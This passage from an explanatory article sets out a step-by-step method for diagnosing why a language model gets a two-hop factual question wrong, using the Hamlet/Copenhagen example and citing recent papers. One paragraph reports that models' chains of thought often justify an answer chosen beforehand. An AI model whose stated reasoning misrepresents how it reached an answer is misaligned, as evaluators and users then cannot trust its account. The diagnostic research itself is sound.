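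Next, the evaluator asks the question several times in different words. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose this as a general test of whether a model can access its knowledge. If any equivalent prompt produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. About ten rewordings were enough for mostly stable labels.

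If one of ten answers is right here, the model probably isn't missing the fact, because it would be unlikely to name Copenhagen at random. It might still name the city by associating it directly with Hamlet. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the same test would be nearly useless, since ten independent guesses include at least one right answer 94% of the time. Even on the questions that Kim and colleagues classed as semantic illusions, a Gemma model typically succeeded with only about 17% of the rewordings, and a Llama model with 13%.

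If the model says Denmark every time, the evaluator can rule out an unlucky sample, but little else. The test cannot distinguish a fact the model lacks from one it cannot retrieve, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and trying more prompts can only reduce the number of facts that seem inaccessible. Consistency also does not imply that the model lacks the fact, since *HACK* (2025) documents cases in which a model is highly certain of a wrong answer although it can produce the right one.

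The evaluator now asks separately which country Hamlet comes from and what the capital of Denmark is. If the model gets both right, it can recall each fact when asked directly. During the original task, it may still have failed to recall the second fact, failed to use it, or misread the question. If it gets one wrong, the encoding test of Calderon and colleagues can help show whether the model lacks that fact or has encoded it but can't recall it.

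A model that answers a question correctly once may not recall the fact reliably, as *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out. If it recalls each of two facts in 90% of runs, and the two are independent, it will recall both in only 81%. It would then fail on 19% of the combined questions even if it had no difficulty combining facts. That is close to the highest failure rate in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), where models got up to 18% of the combined questions wrong despite answering both parts correctly. *Composition Collapse* therefore screens out unstable facts first. Some failures remain, and enabling a chain of thought reduces them by a factor of three to five.

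The prompt now states that Hamlet comes from Denmark and that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark. If the model still answers "Denmark", missing or unrecalled facts can't explain the error, so the model either misused the facts or misread the prompt. If it answers correctly, it can combine the facts when the prompt supplies them, and it probably had trouble retrieving them during the task. Supplying one fact at a time would show which one makes the difference.

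The two sentences also hint at how to solve the problem, so the evaluator should mix in some irrelevant facts, but not so many that the test becomes mainly a search for the relevant ones. When Feng and colleagues pooled the missing facts from 500 questions into one prompt, Qwen3 1.7B's score on recent facts fell from 83.6% to 22.2%.

Finally, the evaluator reads the chain of thought in the slow answer. If the chain reaches Copenhagen but the final answer is Denmark, the model found the right answer and then failed to give it. If the chain names a wrong capital, the model recalled a false fact or failed to recall the true one. If the chain states only that Hamlet is Danish, that suggests the model never took the second step of finding the capital, or thought the question asked for a country.

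Another language model can do this reading when there are many chains. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) used GPT-5 to sort errors in mathematics into lost answers, faulty logic, faulty arithmetic and everything else, including bad formatting. But the text isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. In a sample of chains that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model often seemed to have chosen an answer first and then produced figures to justify it. Forcing the model to answer at several points in the chain would show whether its answer really was Copenhagen before it changed.

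Suppose the model answers "Denmark" in the forced answer and in every rewording, gives both facts correctly whenever the evaluator asks for them separately, and answers correctly when both are in the prompt. Its chain reads only "Hamlet is from Denmark, so the answer is Denmark." These results rule out missing facts and make misreading unlikely. The best diagnosis is that the model doesn't retrieve or use the second fact when it has to find the first one itself. The tests can't distinguish a failure to retrieve the fact from a failure to use it, because the model never writes "Copenhagen".

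Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, automated a similar sequence for questions about images. If a model can't say when the actor in a photograph was born, they check whether it recognises him and then repeat the question with his name. They label the error an "unrecallable fact" if the model now answers correctly and an "unknown fact" if it doesn't. The second label is too strong, because a model may know a fact about someone and fail to recall it even when given the name. Vo and colleagues warn that their labels don't establish causes and that an error may have more than one source.

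The labels can still be useful. Vo and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict them from a model's internal activity before it answered. They then chose a matching remedy, such as repairing the image or supplying a fact, and accuracy rose by 31–39 points. Some of that gain must come from the remedies themselves, because supplying the right fact would often help regardless of what caused the error.
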